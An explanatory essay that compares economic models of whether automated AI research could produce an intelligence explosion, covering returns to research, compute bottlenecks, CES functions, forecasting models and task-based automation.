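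Forethought makes the same point with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers that make AI more efficient. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings last 2 months, then 1.5 months, and keep getting shorter, with a singularity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and the two cases are identical for the first two months.

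Likewise, a fizzle can begin with fast progress. In another of Forethought's examples, software first doubles in a month and the returns to research are 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought considers this roughly comparable to the recent yearly growth in the capacity of the best AI systems, which also benefited from more and better chips. The sign of φ + λ − 1 is therefore a poor guide to how much software will improve in the first year, which also depends on the starting pace.

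With returns of 3, by contrast, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. These figures ignore duplicated work. In the law of motion, λ/β determines whether doublings get shorter, but how quickly they shorten depends on λ − β, which equals m − 1. If λ were 0.5 and the returns were still 3, each doubling would take 79% as long as the last. Two forecasters who agree on the returns to research could therefore still differ considerably on the speed of an explosion.

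Physical limits would eventually end any acceleration, but Forethought sees no reason to think that those limits are only slightly above the first AI systems able to do all AI research. On this view, if m is 1.2 today, progress would accelerate for a period that depends on how much room is left before those limits.

### What a static function can still answer

In the law of motion dA/dt = C·A^m, the constant C depends on how much research gets done with today's ideas. A one-time increase in inputs raises C, which changes the timescale of progress but not the shape of its path. If a company permanently doubles the number of chips that run its AI researchers, and λ = 0.5, C rises by 41% and each doubling of A takes 29% less time. At m = 1.2, the singularity comes after about 5.5 years instead of 7.7. At m = 0.8, progress is faster at every stage but still slows down over time.

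Steady growth in the number of chips doesn't change the condition for acceleration either. If AI labor grows with both efficiency and the supply of chips, and chips grow at a constant rate g, the growth rate of A settles at λ·g/(β − λ) whenever λ is below β. With φ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, that is 2.5 times g, so software would progress quickly, but at a constant exponential rate. Forethought suggests that an intelligence explosion is more likely than its fixed-hardware analysis implies, because hardware will probably keep improving. This makes sense if AI research also speeds up the design or production of chips, which would add a second feedback loop, but not if chips merely keep growing at a steady rate.

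A static function is thus the right tool for estimating how much an increase in AI labor would immediately speed up research. Forethought started with this kind of question in 2025. It estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two because so many more researchers would be at work. It then considered the returns to research to work out whether later doublings would be shorter still. The compute bottleneck argument is an objection to both steps.

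Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, studies how far AI can accelerate progress in fields from cancer treatment to software design. In his model, this depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A company deciding whether to spend its next billion dollars on chips or on researchers would do better to study these three factors than to estimate φ, but predicting whether progress will still be accelerating in three years requires φ as well.

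The period has to be short, though. A year may be reasonable for studying a bakery, but even a month might be too long for AI research once it is automated. If software efficiency doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year, and a function that takes A as given becomes steadily less accurate. With φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, quadrupling A would lower the growth rate by about a third with a constant human staff, or raise it by about a third with fully automated research.

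The LessWrong post is therefore right that a CES function alone cannot show whether research will accelerate, though careful sceptics already add the premise that ideas are getting harder to find. The post accepts that a CES function could combine compute and labor inside a law of motion.

Every law of motion with two inputs already contains a static production function. The post uses the Cobb–Douglas form, which multiplies together powers of the stock of ideas, compute and researchers' time. Fixed compute therefore becomes part of the constant C, and extra labor can raise output without limit. This assumption favors an explosion more than the CES functions the sceptics use, and it needs defending just as they do.

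The post improves on the labor-only derivation by letting ideas raise the productivity of compute as well as that of AI researchers. This can reverse the result. Suppose that the stock of chips is fixed and research effort is √(K·L), where K is research compute, and that λ is 1 and φ is 0.2. If better algorithms only allow more AI researchers to run, effort grows with the square root of A, the total exponent is 0.2 + 0.5, or 0.7, and progress slows down. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for each experiment in the same proportion, effort grows in line with A, the exponent is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

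According to the post, the most important unknown is probably how much new ideas will make AI researchers more effective, which nobody can measure yet and which has no historical precedent. The example suggests that the effect of new ideas on experiments deserves as much attention, and even more if compute and labor are complements, because the feedback loop then weakens as labor outgrows compute.

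## The view that both are needed: a CES function inside a law of motion for ideas

A model can use a CES function to describe how compute and labor combine on a given day, and a law of motion to describe what the resulting discoveries do to later research. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* puts the two together in one equation:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ,

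where F is a CES function of research compute K and cognitive labor L.

When a CES function is put inside a law of motion for ideas, the effect of complementarity depends on which inputs better algorithms improve. If they multiply the number of AI researchers but leave the number of experiments unchanged, complementarity can prevent an explosion. If they multiply both equally, it has no effect on whether an explosion happens.

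### Whitfill and Wu's three conditions

The model begins on the day when an AI system can fully replace a human AI researcher. Running one copy takes c units of compute, and the company has K_inf units of inference compute, meaning chips that run finished models. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so the company can run A·K_inf/c copies. With H human researchers, its total labor is

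L = H + A·K_inf/c.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. The first doubling of A raises total labor by only 50%, from 2,000 to 3,000. After ten doublings, the company has about a million AI researchers, humans make up 0.1% of the total, and labor grows almost exactly in proportion to A.

Whitfill and Wu hold the human staff and all the chips fixed and ask whether A grows explosively. If it does, the number of AI researchers grows explosively too. To conclude that the AI researchers' intelligence also grows explosively, Whitfill and Wu need the additional assumption that it keeps rising without limit as training becomes more efficient.

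To derive the conditions for an explosion, divide the law of motion by A. The growth rate of ideas is then θ·A^(φ − 1)·F^λ. Let ε be the percentage by which research effort F rises when A rises by 1%. The same 1% rise in A changes the growth rate by about φ − 1 + ε·λ percent, so growth speeds up whenever

φ + ε·λ > 1.

Whitfill and Wu's conditions follow from the value of ε once AI labor has become very large and research compute has stayed the same:

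| | Research effort when labor is very large | ε | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | proportional to L | 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | proportional to L^(1 − γ) | 1 − γ | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ below 1 | close to its ceiling | 0 | φ > 1 |

When σ is above 1, the condition for growth to keep accelerating is the same as in a model without experiments, because labor eventually accounts for nearly all of the research input. When σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if φ is above 1, and Whitfill and Wu doubt that φ is that high.

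The same returns to research can lead to opposite outcomes depending on σ. With φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, the total is 1.2 if σ is above 1, and research explodes. If σ is 1 and γ is one half, the total is 0.95 and growth slowly declines. If σ is below 1, the total is only 0.7.

These conditions describe where growth ends up, which can take a long time to reach. At σ = 0.99, with γ at one half, the ceiling on research effort is about 6 × 10^29 times today's level. This still counts as a case with no explosion in the model, but physical limits would end progress long before research effort reached the ceiling. Small differences in σ around 1 therefore matter much less in practice than they appear to in the table.

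Growth can also accelerate for a while when σ is well below 1, because ε falls gradually. Suppose φ is 0.7, λ is 1 and γ is one half, so that growth speeds up as long as ε exceeds 0.3. If AI systems do nearly all the research, ε stays above 0.3 until labor reaches about 8 times today's level at ρ = −0.4, and about 70 times at ρ = −0.2. But if automation immediately multiplied labor tenfold, ε would already be below 0.3 at ρ = −0.4. Research would jump to a faster pace, and its growth rate would then decline.

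A CES function holds the elasticity σ constant, but σ might change over time. Whitfill raised this possibility in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the pair had posted an earlier version of their work. If σ starts above 1 and later falls below it, research could explode for a time and then slow down. This could happen if AI researchers at first found many ways to do with fewer experiments and then ran out of new ones.

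Whitfill also considered the case where people still have to do some research tasks. If human and AI labor combine in a Cobb–Douglas function and AI systems can do a fraction a of the tasks, the condition φ + λ > 1 becomes φ + a·λ > 1. With φ = 0.7, λ = 0.5 and σ above 1, AI systems would have to do more than 60% of the tasks to meet this condition. Whitfill offered this only as an example, and noted that if only people can do certain tasks, those tasks will always hold progress back.

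*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, a LessWrong post that argues for a law of motion, lists Whitfill and Wu with Epoch AI and Davidson as having framed the compute question with a CES function. It contrasts this approach with a Jones-style model. The contrast is misleading in Whitfill and Wu's case, because their equation is Jones's law of motion with a CES function in place of research labor.

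The grouping is understandable, though, because Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from a static problem. In their model, a company decides over time how much compute to devote to training and to running models, and how much research to do. Within each year, it chooses the cheapest mix of staff and research compute that will deliver that research. This yearly mix can be used to estimate σ, but it contains no information about φ.

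### Ideas that improve experiments as well as labor

In Whitfill and Wu's equation, A raises the number of AI researchers but leaves K alone, so a thousandfold improvement in algorithms would not let the company run a single extra experiment. Davidson objected to this on the Forum. If software becomes twice as efficient, Davidson argued, a company can run twice as many experiments and also has twice as much cognitive labor, so both inputs double. Leaving out the human staff, the law of motion becomes

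dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(A·K, A·K_inf/c)^λ.

A CES function has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles the output. The A inside the brackets therefore factors out, and F(A·K, A·K_inf/c) equals A·F(K, K_inf/c). Since the chips are fixed, F(K, K_inf/c) is a constant, and

dA/dt = C·A^(φ + λ).

Research now explodes if φ + λ is above 1, whatever the value of σ. (Davidson's condition, φ above 0, is equivalent when λ is 1.) The elasticity still affects the constant C, and therefore the speed of research at each level of A. But labor never outgrows experiments, and the feedback loop does not weaken.

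This version also avoids implying that human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu found implausible. If a fixed human staff does the research and better algorithms allow ever more experiments, labor becomes the scarce input. With σ below 1, the extra experiments eventually stop helping. Human research would then slow down unless φ were above 1, even though fully automated research would accelerate.

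Whitfill agreed with the argument, provided that the same algorithmic progress makes both AI researchers and experiments cheaper to run. Whitfill added that the change affects every case, not only the one where the inputs are complements. At σ = 1, for instance, the factor 1 − γ disappears, which makes an explosion easier. The August 2025 version of the paper thanks the Forum's commenters but keeps the original conditions.

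One reason to expect equal improvement is that many experiments in AI research are small training runs, so an algorithm that halves the cost of training should roughly halve the cost of testing the next algorithm. Forethought points out that past algorithmic improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. But AI systems that do research are trained models, and the cost of running a trained model can fall for reasons that don't make training cheaper, such as better ways of serving many requests at once. Davidson also did not expect the two kinds of efficiency to improve at the same rate.

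### Three paths from the same starting point

For example, let σ = 0.5, γ = 0.5, φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and set θ and all the starting stocks to 1. The CES function then simplifies to 2KL/(K + L). Labor grows in proportion to A in all three cases, while experiments stay fixed, grow in proportion to A, or grow as the square root of A.

If experiments stay fixed, effort is 2A/(1 + A), and multiplying by A^(φ − 1) gives a growth rate of 2√A/(1 + A), which starts at 1 and then falls. If experiments grow in proportion to A, effort equals A and the growth rate is √A, which rises as A grows. Integrating gives A = 1/(1 − t/2)², so A becomes infinite at time 2. If experiments grow as √A, the growth rate is 2√A/(1 + √A), which rises from 1 towards 2.

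| | Experiments fixed | Experiments grow as √A | Experiments grow as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate at A = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Growth rate at A = 4 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Growth rate at A = 100 | 0.20 | 1.82 | 10 |
| Growth rate at A = 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 100 |
| Time to reach A = 100 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Time to reach A = 10,000 | 100 | 5.6 | 1.98 |

The elasticity and the difficulty of finding ideas are the same in every column. Even exact values of σ, φ and λ would therefore not be enough to predict whether research would fizzle out, settle into exponential growth or explode.

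Now suppose that automation multiplies labor by 100 on the first day. The growth rate jumps from 1 to 1.98 in all three cases, because A has not yet changed. When experiments are fixed, growth then falls steadily and returns to its old rate once efficiency has roughly quadrupled. When experiments grow as √A, growth stays just below 2. When they grow in proportion to A, the singularity comes at about time 1 instead of time 2.

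The square root is the borderline for these particular values. More generally, let experiments grow as A^b, with b between 0 and 1. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually determines effort, so ε approaches b. The conditions become:

| What better ideas improve | σ below 1 | σ = 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor only (b = 0) | φ > 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Labor fully, experiments partly | φ + b·λ > 1 | φ + (1 − γ + γb)λ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
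| Both equally (b = 1) | φ + λ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Complementarity is decisive only when the cost of experiments falls more slowly than the cost of labor. Even then, it matters only in a middle range, because an explosion is impossible if φ + λ is below 1 and happens regardless of the elasticity if φ is above 1.

Near the borderline, the early path can be misleading. If experiments in the example grew as A^0.4 instead of A^0.5, the growth rate would rise by about 27% while A grew 15-fold, then decline, returning to its starting value when A had grown about 860-fold. Someone measuring progress during the initial rise would see acceleration and might reasonably expect it to continue.

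### Two kinds of progress

Treating experiments as a fixed power of A is a shortcut. The discoveries that make experiments cheaper may differ from those that make AI researchers cheaper, and one kind may get harder to find faster than the other. Davidson therefore proposed two stocks of ideas, A_exp for the efficiency of experiments and A_cog for the efficiency of cognitive labor. With λ written in, and constants omitted, the equations are

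dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp·F(A_exp·K, A_cog·K_inf)^λ

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog·F(A_exp·K, A_cog·K_inf)^λ.

Both kinds of progress draw on the same research effort, and each has its own φ. Whitfill derived the conditions under which A_cog explodes when σ is below 1. The efficiency with the lower φ grows more slowly in the long run and eventually limits research effort. If labor efficiency, A_cog, is the slower one, effort becomes proportional to A_cog, and the condition for an explosion is φ_cog + λ > 1. If experiment efficiency, A_exp, is slower, effort becomes proportional to A_exp. An explosion in A_cog then requires either φ_exp + λ > 1, so that A_exp also explodes, or φ_cog > 1.

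Davidson restated the result more simply. Labor efficiency explodes if φ + λ is above 1 for both kinds of progress, or if φ_cog alone is above 1, which Davidson considered unrealistic.

Suppose φ_cog is 0.8 and λ is 0.6. If φ_exp is 0.5, then φ_exp + λ is 1.1 and both kinds of efficiency explode, even though the inputs are complements. If φ_exp is 0.3, the sum is 0.9, and experiments prevent an explosion even though the sum for labor, φ_cog + λ, is 1.4, well above the threshold of 1. If σ were above 1, research would explode in both cases, because the faster-growing input would also speed up the slower one.

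Whitfill concluded that whether compute and labor are complements matters only if one kind of progress would explode and the other would not, which he called an update to his view. His conditions concern singularities, so they leave out some milder forms of acceleration. For example, if φ_cog and φ_exp + λ both equal 1, the efficiency of experiments grows at a steady exponential rate, and the growth rate of labor efficiency itself grows exponentially.

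The two-stock version improves on the original model, but it adds a parameter even harder to measure than φ. Historical estimates are mostly of the compute needed to train a model, but the compute researchers need to learn whether an idea works could have fallen faster or slower.

### Whether experiments have to keep up with the frontier

A sceptic can accept this algebra and still deny that better algorithms let researchers run more useful experiments. Perhaps researchers learn little from tests on models far smaller than the ones their company is about to build. In that case, useful tests have to become more demanding as the best models improve.

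*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* includes a second version of the model built on this idea. It replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier:

E = x·K/K_tra,

where K_tra is the compute used to train the company's leading model and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If research compute equals training compute and x is 1, the company can afford one experiment at full scale. If researchers can learn as much from runs a thousandth of that size, x is 1,000 and the company can afford 1,000 experiments.

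Suppose an algorithmic advance doubles the effective compute the company gets from each chip. Its next leading model will also be trained with twice as much effective compute, so a test at the new frontier will need twice as much too. The two effects cancel, so E stays the same. Better ideas therefore raise only labor, and b is 0. With σ below 1, the condition for an explosion is again φ above 1. Whitfill made this reply to Davidson on the Forum.

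Buying chips does not help in this version either, unless the company shifts its spending towards research. If research compute and training compute both triple, E is unchanged. In the simpler version, investment in chips keeps raising the ceiling. The frontier version therefore implies a smaller benefit from compute, even when the supply of chips is growing. Whitfill and Wu think it is not obvious which version is correct, and they reach opposite conclusions about whether compute and labor are complements depending on which one they use.

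In a footnote to his own reply, Whitfill suggested that a lab could avoid this problem by holding the capability of its leading model constant while its algorithms improve. Each frontier-sized test would then need less compute as A rises, and E would grow in proportion to A. If algorithms became 100 times more efficient, a lab that could previously run ten frontier-sized tests could run a thousand. Whitfill said that he needed to think more about this, and Davidson agreed that it would work "at least for a while".

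If the lab freezes the frontier, its AI researchers become more numerous but no more capable, and a competitor that keeps scaling may overtake it. Davidson accepted that the explosion in this case is in the efficiency of running AI systems. The lab could later use its enormous workforce to develop superintelligence, or train its very efficient algorithms with far more compute. That could work, but only if discoveries made with frozen models remain useful for much stronger ones.

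Many algorithms may help mainly in large training runs, a possibility Davidson (2026) examines in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his hypothetical example, mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of a network processes each piece of text, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in runs of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in runs of 10^25. Past measurements of algorithmic progress include some of this extra benefit because companies kept increasing their training compute. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would get less of it.

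Davidson thinks the correction is probably small, because companies likely compare each new model with one from a few months earlier, and training compute does not grow much in between. In his illustration, a gain of about threefold between models released a year apart shrinks to 2.5-fold when training compute is held constant. That calculation assumes training runs stay the same size, but a lab that freezes capability makes its runs smaller as efficiency improves. After a 100-fold gain in efficiency, a model of the same capability takes a hundredth of the compute, and designs that help only in large runs may stop helping. Researchers could then make fast progress on small models and find that much of it did not carry over to larger ones.

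Better extrapolation is an alternative that lets the frontier keep moving. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed extrapolation factor x, however large, has no effect on whether an explosion occurs, because it multiplies the number of experiments by the same factor at all times. It would matter if x kept rising because AI researchers became better than people at predicting large runs from small ones. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, x would have to grow at least as fast as √A to keep growth from eventually slowing, so a 100-fold gain in efficiency would have to bring a tenfold gain in extrapolation.

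That may be feasible for methods whose benefit changes smoothly with scale. It is harder for an innovation that does nothing in small runs, because researchers have no early signal to extrapolate from. The sceptic's reply is therefore convincing for some discoveries but weak for others, such as better training data for a narrow skill, which a lab can often test on a modest model. For research as a whole, b probably lies between 0, its value in the frontier version, and 1, its value in Davidson's first equation. AI companies could estimate b from their records of how large a trial had to be before they trusted its result.

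### The AI Futures Project's forecasting model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a CES function inside a law of motion to make forecasts. It simulates when AI systems will take over coding and then research at the leading company, and how fast progress will be afterwards. Its developer, the AI Futures Project, also produced *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

At each moment, the model takes the coding labor from people and AI systems and reduces it to allow for duplicated work. A CES function then combines this labor with the compute available for experiments. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, or a σ of about 0.87, so the two inputs are mild complements. Unlimited coding labor would therefore speed up research by only a finite factor, with a 90% range among the forecasters of 2 to about 200.

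The model next multiplies the result by research taste, meaning skill at choosing and designing experiments. This gives total research effort, which enters a law of motion for software efficiency S:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β)·(research effort).

More efficient software produces more capable AI systems, which have better taste and do more of the coding, and the loop begins again.

Taste multiplies the whole CES function, so a 1% improvement in taste raises research effort by 1%, no matter how short of compute the company is. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective training compute. Even if coding labor and experiments stayed constant, progress would accelerate whenever m exceeded β, or equivalently whenever φ + m > 1. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the original version gave a 38% chance of such a singularity.

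The model can therefore produce an explosion even though σ is below 1 and better software does not directly reduce the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu could not get this result because they treat all labor as equal in quality. The difference depends on the assumption that better judgment can make up for missing experiments in a way that more workers cannot. This is plausible over some range. A researcher who can tell in advance which one of ten experiments will succeed needs a tenth of the compute. But even a perfect judge has to run the remaining experiment to learn its result. The model includes an upper limit on taste, and forecasts of what happens after automation depend heavily on how quickly taste improves before reaching that limit.

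Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made the loop more realistic by simulating the leading company's training runs. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, each discovery immediately provides more AI labor, but in practice a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from many of its discoveries. They report that including this delay somewhat slowed takeoff and made very fast takeoffs less likely.

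The next surprise was in the opposite direction, as AI appeared to speed up progress more than the model had forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cited an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

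In response, they kept the equations and selected the simulated histories that matched the new estimate. In these histories, the median date for an AI system that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 gave later dates. The selection changes the weight on different parameter values, so it can't correct an error in the equations. The group looked for the cause of the surprise in both the parameters and the structure of the model, but reached no firm conclusion.

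Researchers can also use a model of this kind to answer policy questions that they can't answer with a production function. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model. In this model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because companies continue their research during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

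## The view that the division of tasks must also change over time

A CES function with fixed weights describes research in which the division of tasks between people and machines stays the same, but automation shifts tasks from people to machines. If AI systems write the code this year and also choose the experiments next year, research depends less on people than before, so the weight on human labor has to fall.

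Until an AI system can fully replace a human researcher, people and AI systems share the work, and the tasks left to people could hold back everything else. Whitfill and Wu avoided this problem by starting their model on the day when full replacement becomes possible. Some economists instead let the division of tasks change along with the stock of ideas. In their models, σ measures how readily one task can substitute for another, such as writing code and interpreting results, rather than how readily thinking can substitute for experiments.

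### How automation changes the weights

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), treat AI as the latest step in two centuries of automation. They begin with Joseph Zeira's model, in which output is a Cobb–Douglas function of many tasks. Workers do each task until it is automated, and then machines do it. The exponent on capital reflects the share of automated tasks, so growth should speed up as automation spreads. But US growth was roughly stable for most of the twentieth century, while automation continued.

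Aghion and colleagues make the model fit this record by treating the tasks as complements. Let α be the share of tasks that machines do. If capital K spreads evenly over these tasks, each gets K/α, and each of the remaining tasks gets L/(1 − α) of labor. Putting these amounts into a CES function of tasks gives

Y = A·[α^(1 − ρ)·K^ρ + (1 − α)^(1 − ρ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

This is the familiar CES function of capital and labor, except that its weights depend on α. If an economist had estimated the weights in 1950 and used them to forecast output in 2020, the forecast would have been wrong even if σ had stayed the same, because machines took over many tasks in between and that changed the weights.

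When tasks are complements, automating more of them affects output in the same way as adding workers and removing machines. A bakery that buys a kneading machine frees its bakers to concentrate on shaping and selling, but its equipment budget now has to cover kneading too. At σ = 0.5, raising the automated share of tasks, α, from 50% to 75% has the same effect on output as quadrupling the number of workers and scrapping 56% of the machines. Automation raises output only if machines are plentiful enough that each automated task gets more capital than each human task gets labor.

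Aghion and colleagues also show that automation can continue forever without speeding up growth. In their example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The share of tasks done by people approaches zero, but growth settles at a constant rate and capital's share of income levels off at about a third. They attribute this to an effect the economist William Baumol described in 1967. As some activities become cheap, spending shifts towards those that are essential and hard to improve, and these increasingly determine overall growth.

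### The weak-links argument

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the hard-to-improve tasks weak links. In their model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, but the tasks are strong complements (σ = 0.3). A firm automates a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people.

This distinction affects how forecasters should read estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor. When wages rise, firms automate more tasks, so capital replaces labor more readily than it would if the division of tasks were fixed. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates such as Oberfield and Raval's 0.5 to 0.7 as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. A modeller who uses 0.7 as the elasticity between AI research tasks may be understating the bottlenecks.

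Computers provide some evidence that σ is below 1. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, firms would have shifted so much work towards cheap computing that its share of income would have risen.

With σ below 1, infinitely productive machines can raise output only up to a ceiling, given by the same formula as the one for scarce compute, with 1 − s in place of γ. If the tasks they take over account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

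(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of US output, so infinite productivity in everything software now does would raise GDP by only about 2% at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive tasks worth a third of GDP. Output then rises by about 18% at σ = 0.3, by 50% at σ = 0.5 and more than threefold at σ = 0.75.

The same formula implies that a research team's output would double at σ = 0.5 if AI did half of the team's work, measured by cost, at infinite speed. This assumes that the amount of work on the other tasks stays fixed. If the people whose tasks AI took over moved to the remaining ones, output would quadruple, so weak links hold back a company less when it can reassign its staff.

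In Benjamin Jones's model, a small improvement in AI's productivity at the research tasks it already does speeds up research in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. If that share is 30%, a 1% improvement speeds up research by 0.3%. This gain shrinks as AI gets better at a fixed set of tasks and grows as AI takes on more tasks.

History suggests that machines taking over more tasks has been very important for productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They calculate that at least 87% of the productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had kept improving at their historical rate but had never taken over another task.

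These figures are preliminary. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points. The 87% figure also depends on ChatGPT's judgments, though the argument that improving machines need new tasks does not.

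Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. If people always have to do some of them, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes. If the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, either outcome is possible.

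When Jones and Tonetti base the simulation on US private business, these futures are indistinguishable for about 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. When they assume that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

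Charles Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. That is plausible for an economy with many nurses and electricians, but AI research may be different because nearly all of its tasks take place on computers. AI research may also have higher returns to effort than the one third that Jones and Tonetti assume by setting φ to −2, which makes β equal to 3.

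### Two conditions for an explosion in AI research

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the task model to AI research. Jones's law of motion treats research labor as a single quantity, so enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and distinguishes two ways AI can improve.

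Capability is the share α of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of compute yields on those tasks. Writing better code for the same cost is a gain in efficiency, because AI could already write code. Learning to do a task that only people could do before is a gain in capability.

Tadepalli holds fixed the number of human researchers, L, and the compute that runs AI systems. Let X be the resulting AI labor, measured in human researchers. Research effort R then has the form that Aghion and colleagues derived, with X in place of capital:

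R = [α^(1 − ρ)·X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1 − ρ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

If AI can do so many tasks that X would be spread too thinly, people help with some of the automated tasks, and R is simply L + X. With σ = 0.5 and a human staff that would produce 1 unit of research on its own, research effort is:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor equal to the staff | 100 times the staff | 10,000 times the staff | Unlimited |
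|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 55 | 99 | 100 |
| 99% | 2 | 101 | 5,050 | 10,000 |

Research effort becomes very large only when both the amount of AI labor and the share of tasks AI can do increase. If AI can do only half the tasks, increasing AI labor from 100 to 10,000 times the human staff adds almost nothing to research effort, because people cannot keep up with their half. Raising the automated share from 50% to 99% adds nothing if AI labor only equals the human staff, because the same small AI workforce has to cover more tasks.

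This pattern arises because research effort has two upper limits. One is L + X, the total amount of labor. The other is L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), the amount of research possible with unlimited AI labor while people still have to do a share 1 − α of the tasks.

To turn this into a dynamic model, Tadepalli makes both kinds of improvement depend on the stock of ideas, A. Efficiency is proportional to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do is A^(−μ), which shrinks as A grows but never reaches zero. If η is 1 and μ is 0.5, each doubling of A doubles efficiency and reduces that share by 29%.

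As A grows, the first limit rises in proportion to A^η and the second in proportion to A^(μ/(1 − σ)). Research effort eventually follows whichever rises more slowly. So ε, the percentage by which effort rises when A rises by 1%, approaches the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ). Growth accelerates if ε·λ exceeds β, the same condition as in Whitfill and Wu's model, so an explosion requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

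The first inequality requires AI labor to grow fast enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find. The second requires the tasks left to people to shrink fast enough.

Suppose λ and β are both 1 and σ is 0.5. If η is 2 and μ is 0.25, AI labor grows very quickly, but the human tasks shrink too slowly and ε falls to 0.5. People are then the bottleneck, as in Baumol's account. If η is 0.5 and μ is 2, automation spreads very quickly, but AI labor grows too slowly and ε is again 0.5. This case is like an economy whose population grows too slowly to sustain discovery. In both cases, the growth rate eventually halves each time A quadruples.

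If the division of tasks is fixed, μ is zero, and the second condition fails whenever ideas get harder to find. This matches Whitfill and Wu's result for labor and experiments when σ is below 1. If the division can change, research explodes even with σ at zero, where no task can make up for any other, as long as λη and λμ both exceed β. A higher σ means weaker complementarity between tasks, so automation doesn't have to spread as fast. At a σ of 0.61, μ has to be only 39% as large as at zero.

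This depends on μ staying constant, so that each doubling of A automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks. If the last 5% of tasks could never be automated, research effort could not exceed 400 times what the staff could do alone at σ = 0.5, or about 72 times at σ = 0.3. Acceleration would then have to end, though possibly after much progress.

### What recent data imply

A has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ and β separately. Tadepalli estimates two ratios, λη/β and λμ/((1 − σ)β), both of which must exceed 1. The first, the efficiency returns, is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The second, the capability returns, is how many times the limit set by human tasks doubles for the same increase in input. If past research input and technology grew at steady rates, growth rates are enough to calculate both ratios.

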